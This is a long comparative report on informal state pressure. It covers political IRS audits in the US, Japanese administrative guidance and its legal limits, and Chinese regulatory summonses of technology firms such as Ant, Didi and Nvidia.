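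Nixon had appointed Walters because he expected obedience. The attorney general had promised that Walters was "the guy who would cooperate", according to the trade publication Tax Notes. Walters's notes record that Dean did not claim to be acting on the President's orders. But on 8 September 1971, the tapes recorded Nixon telling his domestic policy adviser, John Ehrlichman, to use the IRS against political enemies, as The Christian Science Monitor's *President Richard Nixon* recounts. They also recorded Haldeman telling Nixon, four days after Dean's meeting with Walters, that Dean was working "through IRS".

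### What the IRS did

The White House got further with Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman. The IRS normally postponed politically sensitive inquiries until after an election, but it interviewed O'Brien in August 1972 because Ehrlichman kept asking about him. It had already examined his returns and collected a small amount of extra tax, and it found nothing more to pursue. Ehrlichman later testified that the IRS had been auditing Republicans without such delays. He also testified that he wanted the agency to "turn up something and send him to jail before the election", which undercut an otherwise fair complaint.

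The White House could also get private tax information from a subordinate without asking the commissioner. John Caulfield, a White House aide, testified that an assistant commissioner gave him details of audits of the evangelist Billy Graham, the actor John Wayne and eight other entertainers. Caulfield passed the details on in the autumn of 1971, about a year before Dean took his list to Walters.

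Caulfield also testified that the same official had used an anonymous letter to start an audit of Robert Greene, a reporter who had written about a friend of Nixon's. Staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation found no such letter in the IRS file. New York State had audited Greene, and the staff believed the state did so for unrelated reasons.

The staff also checked whether the IRS had audited the White House's opponents unusually often. The 216 people in Dean's testimony had filed 842 returns over four years, and the IRS audited 187 of those returns, or 22 per cent. The usual rate for people with incomes above $50,000 was about 14 per cent, or about 118 audits for this many returns. Nearly half the returns reported less than $50,000, so the normal number was probably lower. The audit rate for people on the list that Dean gave Walters was 26 per cent.

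The staff nevertheless found no sign of White House pressure in the files. Many of the people were writers and journalists with large business deductions, which tend to attract audits. Computers had also picked 425 of the 491 returns from the first group that the IRS considered auditing. That makes political targeting less likely at the first step, but IRS employees then decided which of the 491 to audit, and the computer selection doesn't account for their choices. The staff could have settled the matter by comparing the opponents with other taxpayers of the same occupation and income.

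The staff wrote that the details of individual cases would support their conclusion, but confidentiality prevented them from publishing those details. This protected the opponents' finances from further exposure, but it also kept readers from checking the finding that the IRS had treated the opponents fairly.

### The Special Service Staff

The IRS did much more to political activists whom no White House aide had named. In 1969, after Congress and the White House complained that it was neglecting activist and "ideological" groups, it created a secret headquarters unit, the Special Service Staff. The unit kept files on 8,000 people and 3,000 groups, including the Ford Foundation and 50 branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. It took many of its names from lists that the FBI and the Justice Department supplied.

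*Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), by the Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations, gives the fullest account of the political use of tax scrutiny. The IRS had decentralised in 1952 to protect itself from political influence, and its local offices normally decided whom to investigate. A new headquarters unit could bypass them. Its managers expected local staff to reject weak cases, but local staff often treated its referrals as orders. In one case, the unit alleged that some leaders of a civil liberties library in San Francisco were Communists. The auditor thought this did not justify an audit but examined the library anyway, and found no violation. In another case, an officer investigated a woman because she had the same name as an activist's wife.

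Most of the people on file never faced an audit. The unit checked about 5,000 taxpayers and referred only 225 cases to local offices. By June 1975 its work had produced roughly $600,000 in tax assessments, and four cases accounted for $501,000 of that. If activists had been unusually prone to tax evasion, the unit should have found more. In 1970 Tom Huston, a White House aide, had told Haldeman that audits could also turn up valuable intelligence.

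The unit had a precedent under President Kennedy. In November 1961 a reporter asked him about donations to right-wing extremists. Kennedy said the government could not interfere with their opinions, but he was sure the tax authorities examined whether the money was taxable. The next day an IRS official asked for a list of organisations to examine, and a colleague listed 18, drawing partly on magazine articles and choosing none on the basis of evidence of a tax violation.

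The IRS later added left-wing groups, partly to avoid the charge that it was singling out one ideology. Kennedy telephoned the commissioner in July 1963 to urge an aggressive programme against both sides. A task force eventually recommended revoking the tax exemptions of 15 groups, 14 of them right-wing, but the IRS approved only four of the revocations. Kennedy's first remark worked much as an examiner's hint works on a bank, in that his officials acted within a day although he hadn't asked for anything.

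The Senate committee credits Donald Alexander, who replaced Walters as commissioner, with abolishing the Special Service Staff when he learned of it in 1973. TIME's *Stealth and Taxes* dates the closure to three days after the magazine exposed the unit. Both accounts may be right, and the timing suggests that publicity at least hurried him. Secrecy had protected the unit for four years because people could not object to files they did not know the IRS kept on them.

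### What Congress changed in 1976 and 1998

Before 1976, the FBI could obtain tax returns without telling the IRS why it wanted them. It used some to try to trigger audits of people whose lives it wanted to disrupt. The Tax Reform Act of 1976 rewrote section 6103 of the tax code to keep confidential both returns and almost everything else the IRS collects about a taxpayer, unless a statute allows disclosure. Other agencies generally need a judge's order to see a return for a criminal case unrelated to tax. A president can still request one, but must sign the request personally. Unlawful disclosure is a felony, and the taxpayer can sue for damages.

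Section 6103 restricts who can see tax information but not who can ask for an audit. In 1997 Congress began investigating whether the Clinton administration's IRS was targeting conservative nonprofits, as TIME's *Senate Targets IRS Probes of Conservatives* reported. The next year Congress passed section 7217, which makes it a crime for certain officials to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit or investigation of a particular taxpayer.

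The ban covers the president, the vice president, the staff of their offices and cabinet secretaries other than the attorney general. An IRS employee must report any such request to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's outside auditor. A wilful violation, including a failure to report, carries a fine, up to five years in prison or both. Under this law, Walters would have had to report Dean. Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* notes that Walters never complained to the Justice Department in 1972. Voters went to the polls that year without knowing about Dean's request.

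The law has large gaps. It makes an exception for the attorney general because prosecutors may have good reasons to work with the IRS on tax crimes, but a president can give the attorney general a political order. The law also refers to a "particular taxpayer", so a president who orders scrutiny of every charity that funds protests probably doesn't commit a crime, even though telling the commissioner to audit one named charity is a crime. The law doesn't cover members of Congress, although their complaints helped to create the Special Service Staff.

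The ban also depends on someone reporting a violation. The Conversation's *The weaponization of the federal government has a long history* reports that President Trump's former chief of staff said Trump asked for IRS audits during his first term. If he did, the ban did not deter him from asking, though the request does not prove that an audit followed.

### "Tea Party" as a search term

The next major scandal began with applications for tax exemption. Social welfare groups can qualify if politics is not their main activity, which IRS staff have to judge. In early 2010, staff in Cincinnati began setting aside applications from groups with "Tea Party" in their names, a reference to the conservative movement against taxes and government spending. They also looked for "Patriots" and "9/12".

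In May 2013 the inspector general reported that the IRS had used inappropriate criteria for more than 18 months. Auditors reviewed 298 applications that staff had selected as potentially political, and 96 of them had one of the three terms in the group's name. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 applications and rejected none, applicants had withdrawn 28, and 160 were still open. The harm came mainly from delay, as with the FDIC's pause letters. The open cases had been waiting for between 206 and 1,138 days, some through two elections. Staff had also asked many groups for information the IRS didn't need, including donors' names.

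The inspector general's second audit, in 2017, showed that the IRS had also looked for left-leaning groups. Between 2004 and 2013, the IRS's criteria included "Progressive", "Occupy" and names linked to ACORN, a network of community organisers. This weakens the claim that the IRS targeted only conservatives, but it doesn't show equal treatment, because a search term may catch two groups or 200, and the IRS may handle one side's groups much more slowly than the other's.

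Overloaded IRS employees may have searched for "Tea Party" to save work rather than to pursue political opponents, since reading a name takes less time than studying a group's activities. IRS managers told the auditors that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria, and later investigations found no order from the White House, which suggests a bureaucratic shortcut. However, the shortcut treated a group's viewpoint as a sign that it was breaking the rules, and managers let it continue. Politicians had also been publicly demanding scrutiny of political nonprofits, so employees may have adopted that preference without being ordered to.

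After a two-year investigation, the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee released a joint report in August 2015 that found gross mismanagement at the IRS (Hatch and Wyden, 2015, *Hatch, Wyden at Odds Over IRS Investigation Report Conclusions*). Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman, also saw political bias, but Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat, did not. Committee staff were authorised to read taxpayers' files but had to brief senators on them behind closed doors. The IRS had also lost many emails from Lois Lerner, the head of its exempt organisations division, when her hard drive failed, and employees later erased backup tapes. Bias is harder to rule out without those emails, though their absence doesn't prove it.

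The Justice Department closed its criminal investigation in October 2015, saying it had found bad management but no evidence of a political motive. In 2017 the Trump administration declined to reopen the case against Lerner. The IRS apologised to about 40 conservative groups in a settlement that October, and the government agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle a class action by several hundred more.

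The groups had an advantage over most debanked customers because the IRS sent its questions directly to them. Section 6103 forbids the IRS to reveal a taxpayer's information but doesn't stop taxpayers from revealing their own, so the groups could publish the letters. Some did in early 2012, which alerted the press and Congress more than a year before the audit. Section 6103 also protected donors and other applicants, but it kept each group from seeing how the IRS had treated the others, which the group needed to know to prove unequal treatment.

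### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump announced on social media that the government would take away Harvard's tax exemption, adding, "It's what they deserve!" Section 7217 forbids even indirect requests about a particular taxpayer, and a public announcement that an IRS employee is bound to read might count as one. A defender could say that Trump was predicting a decision or criticising a university, not asking for an audit. Secrecy usually hides evidence of motive, but Harvard could cite this public post in court.

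The law still makes such a threat slow to carry out. The IRS must examine an organisation before revoking its exemption, and the organisation can then appeal within the agency and go to court (Nonprofit Brief, *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status*, 2026). But donors may leave while the case is pending.

In September 2026 the Treasury and the IRS proposed to end the tax exemptions of private schools and colleges that give students help based on race, according to ABC News' *Trump administration pushes to remove tax exemption for private colleges* (2026). Law360's *IRS Moves To Strip Schools' Tax Exemptions Over DEI Policies* reports that up to 18,000 schools could be affected. The administration has a precedent in the Supreme Court's 1983 decision upholding the IRS's refusal to exempt Bob Jones University, which banned interracial dating. Whether helping minority students is comparable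 to that ban is a hard legal question. But the proposal is public and applies to a category of schools, so the schools can object before it takes effect.

Less is known about the administration's plans for nonprofits. On 27 August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were preparing to revoke the exemptions of left-leaning organisations and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. The reported targets included the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded. In a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Democratic senators asked the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whether officials were breaking section 7217. The law covers Bessent as a cabinet member, but he also became acting commissioner of the IRS in August 2025. It is unclear how a ban on asking the agency for an audit applies to the person running it.

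His appointment also weakened an informal check. The refusals of 1972 depended on a commissioner willing to say no and a Treasury secretary who backed him. At least six people led the IRS between January and August 2025, and the agency lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of that year. A temporary head is probably less likely to refuse. With fewer auditors, each politically chosen case also takes a larger share of the time available for ordinary enforcement.

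The administration has tested section 6103 too. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officers. A federal judge in Washington refused in May to block the agreement. The officers asked for about 1.28 million addresses, and the IRS supplied about 47,000 in August. In November another judge there, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found that the sharing probably violated section 6103 and temporarily stopped it. Unlike the people whose returns the FBI took before 1976, immigrants' advocates knew about the agreement and had a statute to sue under.

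The most serious news came in November 2026, when *The New York Times* reported on an IRS memo it had obtained. The memo showed that the agency had begun at least four criminal investigations as part of the administration's crackdown on left-wing groups. The pages its reporters saw did not name the subjects, and the status of the cases is unknown, according to Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026). *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026) adds that IRS officials worked with the FBI and examined the payment records of people who had protested outside an immigration jail in New Jersey.

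Walker calls the inquiries "questionable". That may be right, but the evidence does not establish it, because nobody outside the government knows why the inquiries began, and some of the subjects may have evaded tax. Secrecy protects innocent subjects from publicity, but it also protects the officials if the investigations are political. The investigations may also fall within both gaps in section 7217, because the President's September 2025 directive concerned categories of groups and the attorney general gave the order to pursue tax crimes.

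The earliest document in each file would be the best evidence of why the file was opened. A tip about unpaid payroll tax would suggest ordinary enforcement, while a list of people at a protest would look like the work of the Special Service Staff. The chairs of Congress's tax committees can demand these files under section 6103, but the committees must be in closed session to receive anything that identifies a taxpayer. The public still cannot freely read the Special Service Staff's own files, because the National Archives schedule restricts access to them under the same section.

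## How did Japan bring administrative guidance under law?

The US Congress tried to prevent political tax audits by making it a crime for certain officials to ask for them. Japan let its officials keep using administrative guidance (*gyosei shido*) but limited how they could do it. In administrative guidance, an official body asks a particular person or firm to do something or refrain from it, and the recipient has no legal duty to comply. But the ministry making the request often controls something else the firm needs, such as a licence, an import quota or credit. The firm then faces much the same choice as a US bank whose examiner dislikes one of its customers.

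### A steelmaker refuses to cut production

The most famous example is the 1965 dispute between Sumitomo Metal, a steelmaker, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Demand for steel had fallen, and in July the heads of the six largest producers agreed to cut output to 90 per cent of its recent level. Sumitomo exported more than its rivals and wanted exports left out of the limits, and in November it stopped cooperating. MITI told it to cut production. When the vice-minister, Shigeru Sahashi, threatened to restrict its imports of the coking coal it needed to make steel, Sumitomo replied that it would sue.

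In the usual account, Sumitomo gave in. The legal scholar Frank Upham wrote in an influential 1987 book that the company's president visited the other steelmakers to promise his cooperation. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo had won. MITI never cut Sumitomo's coal below what the company needed to fill its quota. Sumitomo wanted to produce about 10 per cent more than the quota, and its two-month coal reserve would have covered the difference for about 20 months (2 ÷ 0.1).

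The settlement also favoured the company. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for the last quarter of 1965 by 88,000 tons, 55,000 of which it had exported. The industry ignored the exports and deducted only the remaining 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next allocation. In August 1966 Sumitomo announced that it would not comply if the limits continued into October, and MITI ended them that month.

These figures are good evidence about who won, but Miwa and Ramseyer go further and argue that MITI rarely had the means to make firms obey. One famous refusal can't show that, because a smaller company with no coal in reserve might have complied quietly, and no newspaper would have reported it.

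They argue more persuasively that the policy was the steelmakers' own. The steelmakers had designed the cuts themselves and went to MITI hoping its endorsement would bind all six of them and protect them from antitrust prosecution. Guidance can therefore serve the firms that ask for it as well as the officials who give it.

### The Bank of Japan's lending targets

The Bank of Japan, the central bank, used "window guidance" for thirty years to influence how much banks lent. It gave selected commercial banks lending targets. *Window Guidance by the Bank of Japan* (Rhodes and Yoshino, 1999), which covers 1961 to 1991, reports that the banks had no legal obligation to comply. But they borrowed from the central bank, so they had reason to keep its goodwill.

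Rhodes and Yoshino separate two questions: whether the guided banks obeyed, and whether their obedience controlled lending in the whole economy. Suppose that guided banks hold 600 of every 1,000 yen of loans and obey the central bank's request to expand lending by 10 per cent instead of 15. They lend 30 yen less than they would have. If other lenders take on 20 yen of that business, total lending is only 10 yen lower than it would have been, even though every guided bank obeyed.

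Angrick and Yoshino (2018), in *From window guidance to interbank rates*, compiled Japan's window guidance targets from newspapers and industry sources, which suggests that the central bank published little about them. They found that limits on the quantity of lending became less effective over time, while interest rates became more important. China's central bank later used window guidance too.

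### What the courts allowed

Japanese courts began to limit this kind of leverage well before the legislature did. In the late 1960s a group applied to MITI for permission to ship industrial equipment to trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. MITI refused because some of it was on a list of goods that the United States and its allies had agreed not to sell to communist countries. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held that the refusal was illegal because it served a purpose outside the export law. The law let MITI consider direct economic reasons, but not the danger that the United States might retaliate.

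The oil cartel cases concerned companies that cut production and fixed prices in the early 1970s under an arrangement that MITI helped them design and enforce. A 1962 law authorised MITI to advise companies on output and propose prices. Prosecutors charged the companies anyway, and the trial court convicted them in 1980. It reasoned that the companies could have ignored MITI's advice because it was not binding, and that the price-fixing had been their own idea. The Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984 but acquitted two companies and one executive, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

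Miwa and Ramseyer's conclusion that following MITI's instructions was a crime is too broad. The trial court relied partly on the fact that the companies had started the cartel, so its reasoning might not apply to a cartel started by a ministry. In a parallel case about production cuts, the court acquitted the companies' trade association. But after the convictions, companies that obeyed the ministry could not be sure its approval would protect them in court, and those that ignored it still risked its displeasure.

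The leading case on pressure against an unwilling party concerned a planned block of flats in Tokyo. The building law gave officials 21 days to check a plan and approve it if it met the legal standards. According to the Supreme Court's judgment, a company applied for approval on 28 October 1972. In December, Tokyo officials asked it to settle with neighbours who opposed the building, and the company met them more than ten times.

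On 15 February 1973 Tokyo announced new height limits, due to take effect on 19 April. It also decided to withhold permits until developers had settled with their neighbours. The company feared that further delay would bring its building under the new limits, so on 1 March it asked a review board to make the officials act. The company eventually paid the neighbours compensation, received its permit and sued Tokyo for the cost of the delay.

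The company lost in the district court in 1978 and partly won on appeal in 1979. In July 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the appeal ruling. It held that officials may delay a permit for a reasonable time while the applicant voluntarily cooperates with their guidance, but must decide the application once the applicant sincerely and clearly refuses to cooperate any longer. Tokyo therefore owed damages for the delay after 1 March 1973, but not for the months of talks before that date.

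The Court allowed one exception, under which officials may keep waiting if the applicant's refusal would offend society's sense of justice, once they have weighed the applicant's loss against the public need. The Court gave no example. A commentary in *Administrative Law*, a survey of Japanese decisions from 1985 and 1986, welcomed the limit on guidance but criticised this standard as hazy. A developer deciding whether to refuse can't easily tell whether the exception applies, which favours the officials.

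Musashino, a suburb of Tokyo, was harsher. Its schools were overcrowded, so it asked developers to donate money or land for new ones. When a developer refused, the mayor denied its buildings water. He posted the applications for water back or sent applicants home with them. Prosecutors charged him in 1978. His lawyers argued that he had only postponed accepting the applications while guidance continued, and had not refused them. In a ruling published by the Courts of Japan, the Tokyo High Court rejected this defence because the law required a water supplier to accept customers unless it had a legitimate reason not to. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1989.

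In February 1993 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a developer who had already paid Musashino what the city called a donation. The Court treated the payment as compelled. Miwa and Ramseyer read the decision as allowing developers to sue for refunds, which could give a remedy even to those who had given in to the pressure. The 1985 ruling had protected an applicant only from the moment it openly refused.

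### The guidance articles of the 1993 Act

In November 1993 Japan's legislature put rules on administrative guidance into a statute, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993, English version from Japanese Law Translation). Suppose an official in a ministry that licenses fireworks factories phones one of them and asks it to stop making large rockets.

Under Article 32, the official must stay within the ministry's task and rely only on the factory's voluntary cooperation. If the ministry is responsible for safety, the official may raise the danger of fire but not the political views of the people who buy the rockets. The article also forbids treating the factory worse for refusing.

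Article 33 covers guidance about a pending application. If the factory has applied to expand and the official wants a smaller building, the official may not obstruct the application by continuing to press for one after the applicant has clearly refused. This rule follows the 1985 decision, but the article doesn't mention that decision's "sense of justice" exception.

Article 34 bars officials from forcing a business to comply with guidance by hinting at a licensing power they cannot use or do not intend to use.

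Article 35 requires the official to make clear what the request is, what it is for and who is responsible for it. An official who mentions a power over the factory's licence must also cite the legal provision, state its conditions and explain why they are met. If the request was oral, the factory can ask for all of this in writing. The official must provide it unless doing so would cause "extraordinary administrative inconvenience", the request calls for action on the spot, or the factory already has the same information in writing.

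If the ministry wants to make the same request of every fireworks factory, Article 36 requires it to set standards in advance and normally to publish them.

A 2014 amendment, in force from 2015, added Article 36-2, which lets recipients ask the agency to stop guidance they believe is unlawful. The agency must investigate and, if it agrees, stop the guidance or take other necessary measures. Another new article lets anyone who knows of a legal violation ask an agency to issue guidance against it, so a rival or neighbour can also use the amendment to prompt official pressure.

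If these rules had existed in 1965, Sahashi would have had to explain which provision let MITI restrict a company's coal because it made too much steel. That would have been difficult, since MITI had no statutory authority over steel output.

### Why a firm might still not object

In principle, a firm can easily use its right to a written statement, but doing so may make it seem to be preparing a lawsuit against the people who will decide its next application. Article 32 forbids retaliation, but an official who delays that application by a month can blame a heavy workload. Legal scholar Yamamoto's *A Study of the Illegality of Administrative Guidance* says that even people who privately disagree with guidance find it difficult to refuse in practice.

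The Act's guidance articles do not require agencies to count how often firms ask for written statements, although the count would be an obvious measure of the Act's effect. A low count could mean either that officials already put their guidance in writing or that firms are afraid to ask.

The right to have guidance stopped applies only to guidance that is based on a statute and aims to correct a violation of law, and it does not apply if the agency has already heard the recipient's side. MITI's demand that Sumitomo make less steel would not have qualified, because it had no statutory basis and Sumitomo had broken no law. The right therefore excludes the requests with the weakest legal basis. The agency that gave the guidance also decides whether it was unlawful.

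The Act's guidance articles do not apply to local governments, so they would not have covered Tokyo's withheld permit or Musashino's demands for donations. Developers there still have to rely on the court decisions or on local rules. The articles also exempt guidance given expressly to collect information that an agency needs for its work, which could cover many of a supervisor's questions. The Bank of Japan probably falls outside the Act's definition of an administrative body, although its window guidance had ended before the Act passed.

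Yamamoto notes that the courts and most scholars accept that a firm can sue for damages over guidance under the law on state compensation. But the Tokyo developer waited more than twelve years after its refusal for a final judgment, and few businesses would delay a project that long on principle. The court decisions probably help most by letting officials and firms predict how a court would rule, so that a firm with a good lawyer can refuse earlier.

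### Consensus or evasion?

Defenders of guidance see it as a quick way to reach agreement where a statute would be slow or too crude. The economist Takafusa Nakamura, quoted by Miwa and Ramseyer, credited MITI's "strong administrative leadership" with enabling companies to make daring investments. The commentary on the Tokyo case describes a school of thought that regards guidance as necessary for building healthy cities, and even as a kind of customary law. The case shows the appeal of this view, since a tall building can meet every legal standard and still shade the house next door. A negotiated change to the plans might suit both sides better than a lawsuit.

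Critics see administrative guidance as a way around the law. According to *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, a history of Japanese antitrust policy, cartels became widely legal or tolerated after the American occupation ended in 1952, through guidance, amendments to the antitrust law and special statutes that bypassed it. MITI could give guidance without anyone's approval, whereas an amendment had to pass the legislature.

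The two views are easier to reconcile for the flats than for steel or oil. The neighbours took part in the talks with the developer, so a settlement could reflect the interests of the people most affected. The steelmakers and oil companies agreed among themselves and with MITI, but their customers, who would pay the higher prices, had no part in the consensus.

The 1993 Act does little about this problem because it mostly protects the recipient of the guidance. If an official asked a Japanese bank to drop a fireworks retailer, the bank could request the reasons in writing, but the retailer could not.

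## How does China steer technology firms by summons and unwritten guidance?

Chinese officials informally pressure technology companies in two main ways. In a regulatory summons (*yuetan*), they call in a company's managers and tell them what must change, and they often announce the meeting afterwards. In window guidance, a term first used for central banks' lending instructions, they tell companies what to do without publishing anything. Outsiders therefore know far more about summonses than about window guidance, which they learn about mostly from anonymous sources in the press.

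### What happens at a summons

Several agencies can summon a company, each under its own law. In 2015 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued rules on summoning online news providers. Officials can use the meeting to warn a company that has committed a serious violation, point out problems or order corrections, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services*. Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies* (2015) says national or local officials may call in the company's head or chief editor on ten grounds, such as handling complaints slowly. Officials record the talk in the company's annual inspection file. A company that does not make the corrections may face closure, heavy fines or the loss of its licence.

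The Cybersecurity Law, whose latest amendments took effect in January 2026, applies to all network operators. As translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Article 58 lets provincial or higher authorities summon an operator's head over "relatively significant security risks" or a security incident, without first finding a violation. The operator must then do what the authorities require, whereas a Japanese company may legally refuse administrative guidance.

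Financial regulators have a similar power. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Banking Regulation and Supervision* (2003) lets the banking regulator question a bank's directors and senior managers about its operations and risks. If the bank misses a deadline for fixing a breach of prudential rules, the regulator may suspend some of its business, withhold approval for new products or make it replace its managers. Legislators are revising this law, and the draft they took up in August 2026 adds to regulators' consumer protection duties, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to revise banking regulation law to strengthen consumer protection* (2026).

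An operator that neglects basic security duties and refuses to correct the problem normally faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), which is small for a large company. Managers have more to fear from losing a licence, having an app removed from app stores, or being penalised personally. When the CAC announced in September 2025 that it had summoned the news platform Toutiao and the browser company UCWeb over their content, it said the penalties included "strict disciplinary actions against responsible personnel", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The CAC had begun a two-month campaign against hostile online content the day before, so the announcements also served as a warning to every other platform.

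### Jack Ma's speech and the Ant share offering

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. In autumn 2020 it was about to sell more than $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, the largest offering in history. China's securities regulator approved the Shanghai part on 21 October. Three days later Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, who controlled just over half of Ant's votes, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality. He also compared the body that sets international rules on bank capital to an old people's club.

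On 2 November the central bank and the regulators of banking, securities and foreign exchange jointly summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The official announcement, a single sentence, named the people present but no fault or law. The central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules for online lenders the same day. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering, and the Hong Kong sale stopped too. The summons had imposed no penalty, but the exchange's published decision cited it, together with changes in regulation, as a major event that might make Ant ineligible to list.

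The regulators had a sound financial concern. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent on its own books, so banks and investors would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. The draft rules would require an online lender to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Regulators had also published rules for financial holding companies in September, before Ma spoke.

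But regulators knew about Ant's lending when they approved the offering on 21 October, so the speech is the more likely explanation for the sudden halt, though not for the tighter rules. *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed officials, reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the offering, but no official text confirms this.

Regulators summoned Ant again on 26 December. This time a deputy governor of the central bank published their demands, including that Ant return to its origins in payments. After a third summons in April 2021, the central bank announced that Ant would apply to become a financial holding company, which would put the whole group under the bank's supervision. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan, about $1 billion, for breaking rules on consumer protection, money laundering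 and other matters. This formal penalty came 32 months after the first summons, when Ant had already reorganised.

Ant's value fell by more than 200 times the amount of the fine, from about $315 billion at the planned offering price to about $79 billion in a share buyback in July 2023. The summonses did not cause all of this fall, because the lending rules would have cut Ant's profits anyway and investors had marked down most Chinese technology companies by then.

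Share prices on the day give a narrower measure. Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant, fell about 8 per cent in New York on 3 November 2020, while the US market rose by nearly 2 per cent. This gap of about 10 percentage points does not isolate the effect of the summons, because the draft rules and the suspension came within the same two days.

### Thirty-four platforms and a warning to Didi

On 10 April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. Three days later the regulator, together with the CAC and the tax authority, called in 34 internet companies and gave them a month to find and correct their own violations. The regulator announced the meeting and published the companies' promises to obey the law.

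The industry ministry likewise summoned 25 companies that July and told them to identify their mistakes themselves, according to Kim's *China summons 25 big tech firms including Alibaba and Tencent*. A company told to do this has to guess what officials object to, and the safe course is to give up more than the law requires. The CAC had been more specific in March 2021, when it summoned 11 companies about deepfakes and voice software that had not gone through safety assessments, according to Inquirer Technology's *China summons tech giants over internet security* (2021).

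The ride-hailing company Didi shows that not following a regulator's suggestion can lead to formal action. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the CAC had suggested, weeks before Didi's New York listing, that the company delay it and check its data security, but had not ordered it to wait. Didi listed on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and the next month the CAC fined it 8.03 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for illegally collecting and handling personal data.

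Official texts document the review, the removal of the app and the fine, but only press reports describe the earlier warning. The data violations could have justified a fine even if Didi had never listed abroad, but the timing of the review is much harder to explain without the listing. No published rule in June 2021 expressly required a company like Didi to pass a cybersecurity review before selling shares abroad. China introduced one in February 2022 for platforms with more than a million users' data. This made the earlier private suggestion a legal requirement, after regulators had already put Didi under review and ordered its app removed.

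### Nvidia's chips

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to comply with US export limits. The CAC summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over the chip's alleged security risks and told it to explain the risks and submit evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Unlike the sentence about Ant, the CAC's statement gave a legal basis. It cited laws on cybersecurity and data security, according to MLex's *China's Internet regulator summons Nvidia amid security concerns over H20 chips* (2025).

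The evidence in the statement was weaker. Bloomberg Law's *China Summons Nvidia to Discuss Security Risks of H20 Chip* (2025) reports that the CAC pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Those calls gave China a reason to ask questions, but a proposal to add tracking is not evidence that the H20 already had it. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors" for remote access or control, according to Fortune (2025).

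We know what officials told Nvidia's customers only from press reports. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese agencies were discouraging companies from buying the H20, partly because officials felt insulted by remarks from the US commerce secretary. In September it reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. If the first report is right, the security concern was at least partly a pretext. Officials may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, a purpose for which a cybersecurity law is poorly suited.

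A year later the pressure seemed to be easing. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) says the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report any plans to buy a newer chip, the RTX Pro 5500. It repeats a report in The Information based on two anonymous sources. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) treats this as a relaxation of earlier curbs, but the request did not give the companies permission to buy. American banks that answered a similar request from the FDIC about their crypto plans in 2022 then faced long waits.

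Unwritten instructions probably suit this kind of dispute, because officials can withdraw them without admitting a change of policy and a foreign government has no text to challenge. But instructions that can change so easily make it hard for a company to plan a data centre that will take years to pay for itself.

### Travel, funding and the release of AI models

Chinese AI companies face public rules on what their models may generate, but some of the pressure on their other decisions is private. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The newspaper described this as advice rather than a formal ban, and the government did not publish it.

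In mid-2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI start-up Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on three anonymous sources, one of whom said that officials had also raised restrictions on who may fund AI start-ups. The ministry and the companies did not comment. The talks were apparently consultations, since officials had not decided whether to impose restrictions or what they would cover.

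Legal experts had discussed similar ideas more openly in May. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and, for the most sensitive models, a ban on public release or a limit to domestic use. Their proposal is not government policy, but it gives companies a better idea of what may come than rumours about a meeting.

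By contrast, China's state planning agency announced its decision on Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus. On 27 April 2026 it prohibited the acquisition and required the parties to withdraw, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. Manus had already moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore. The decision was drastic, but the parties knew which agency had made it and what they had to undo.

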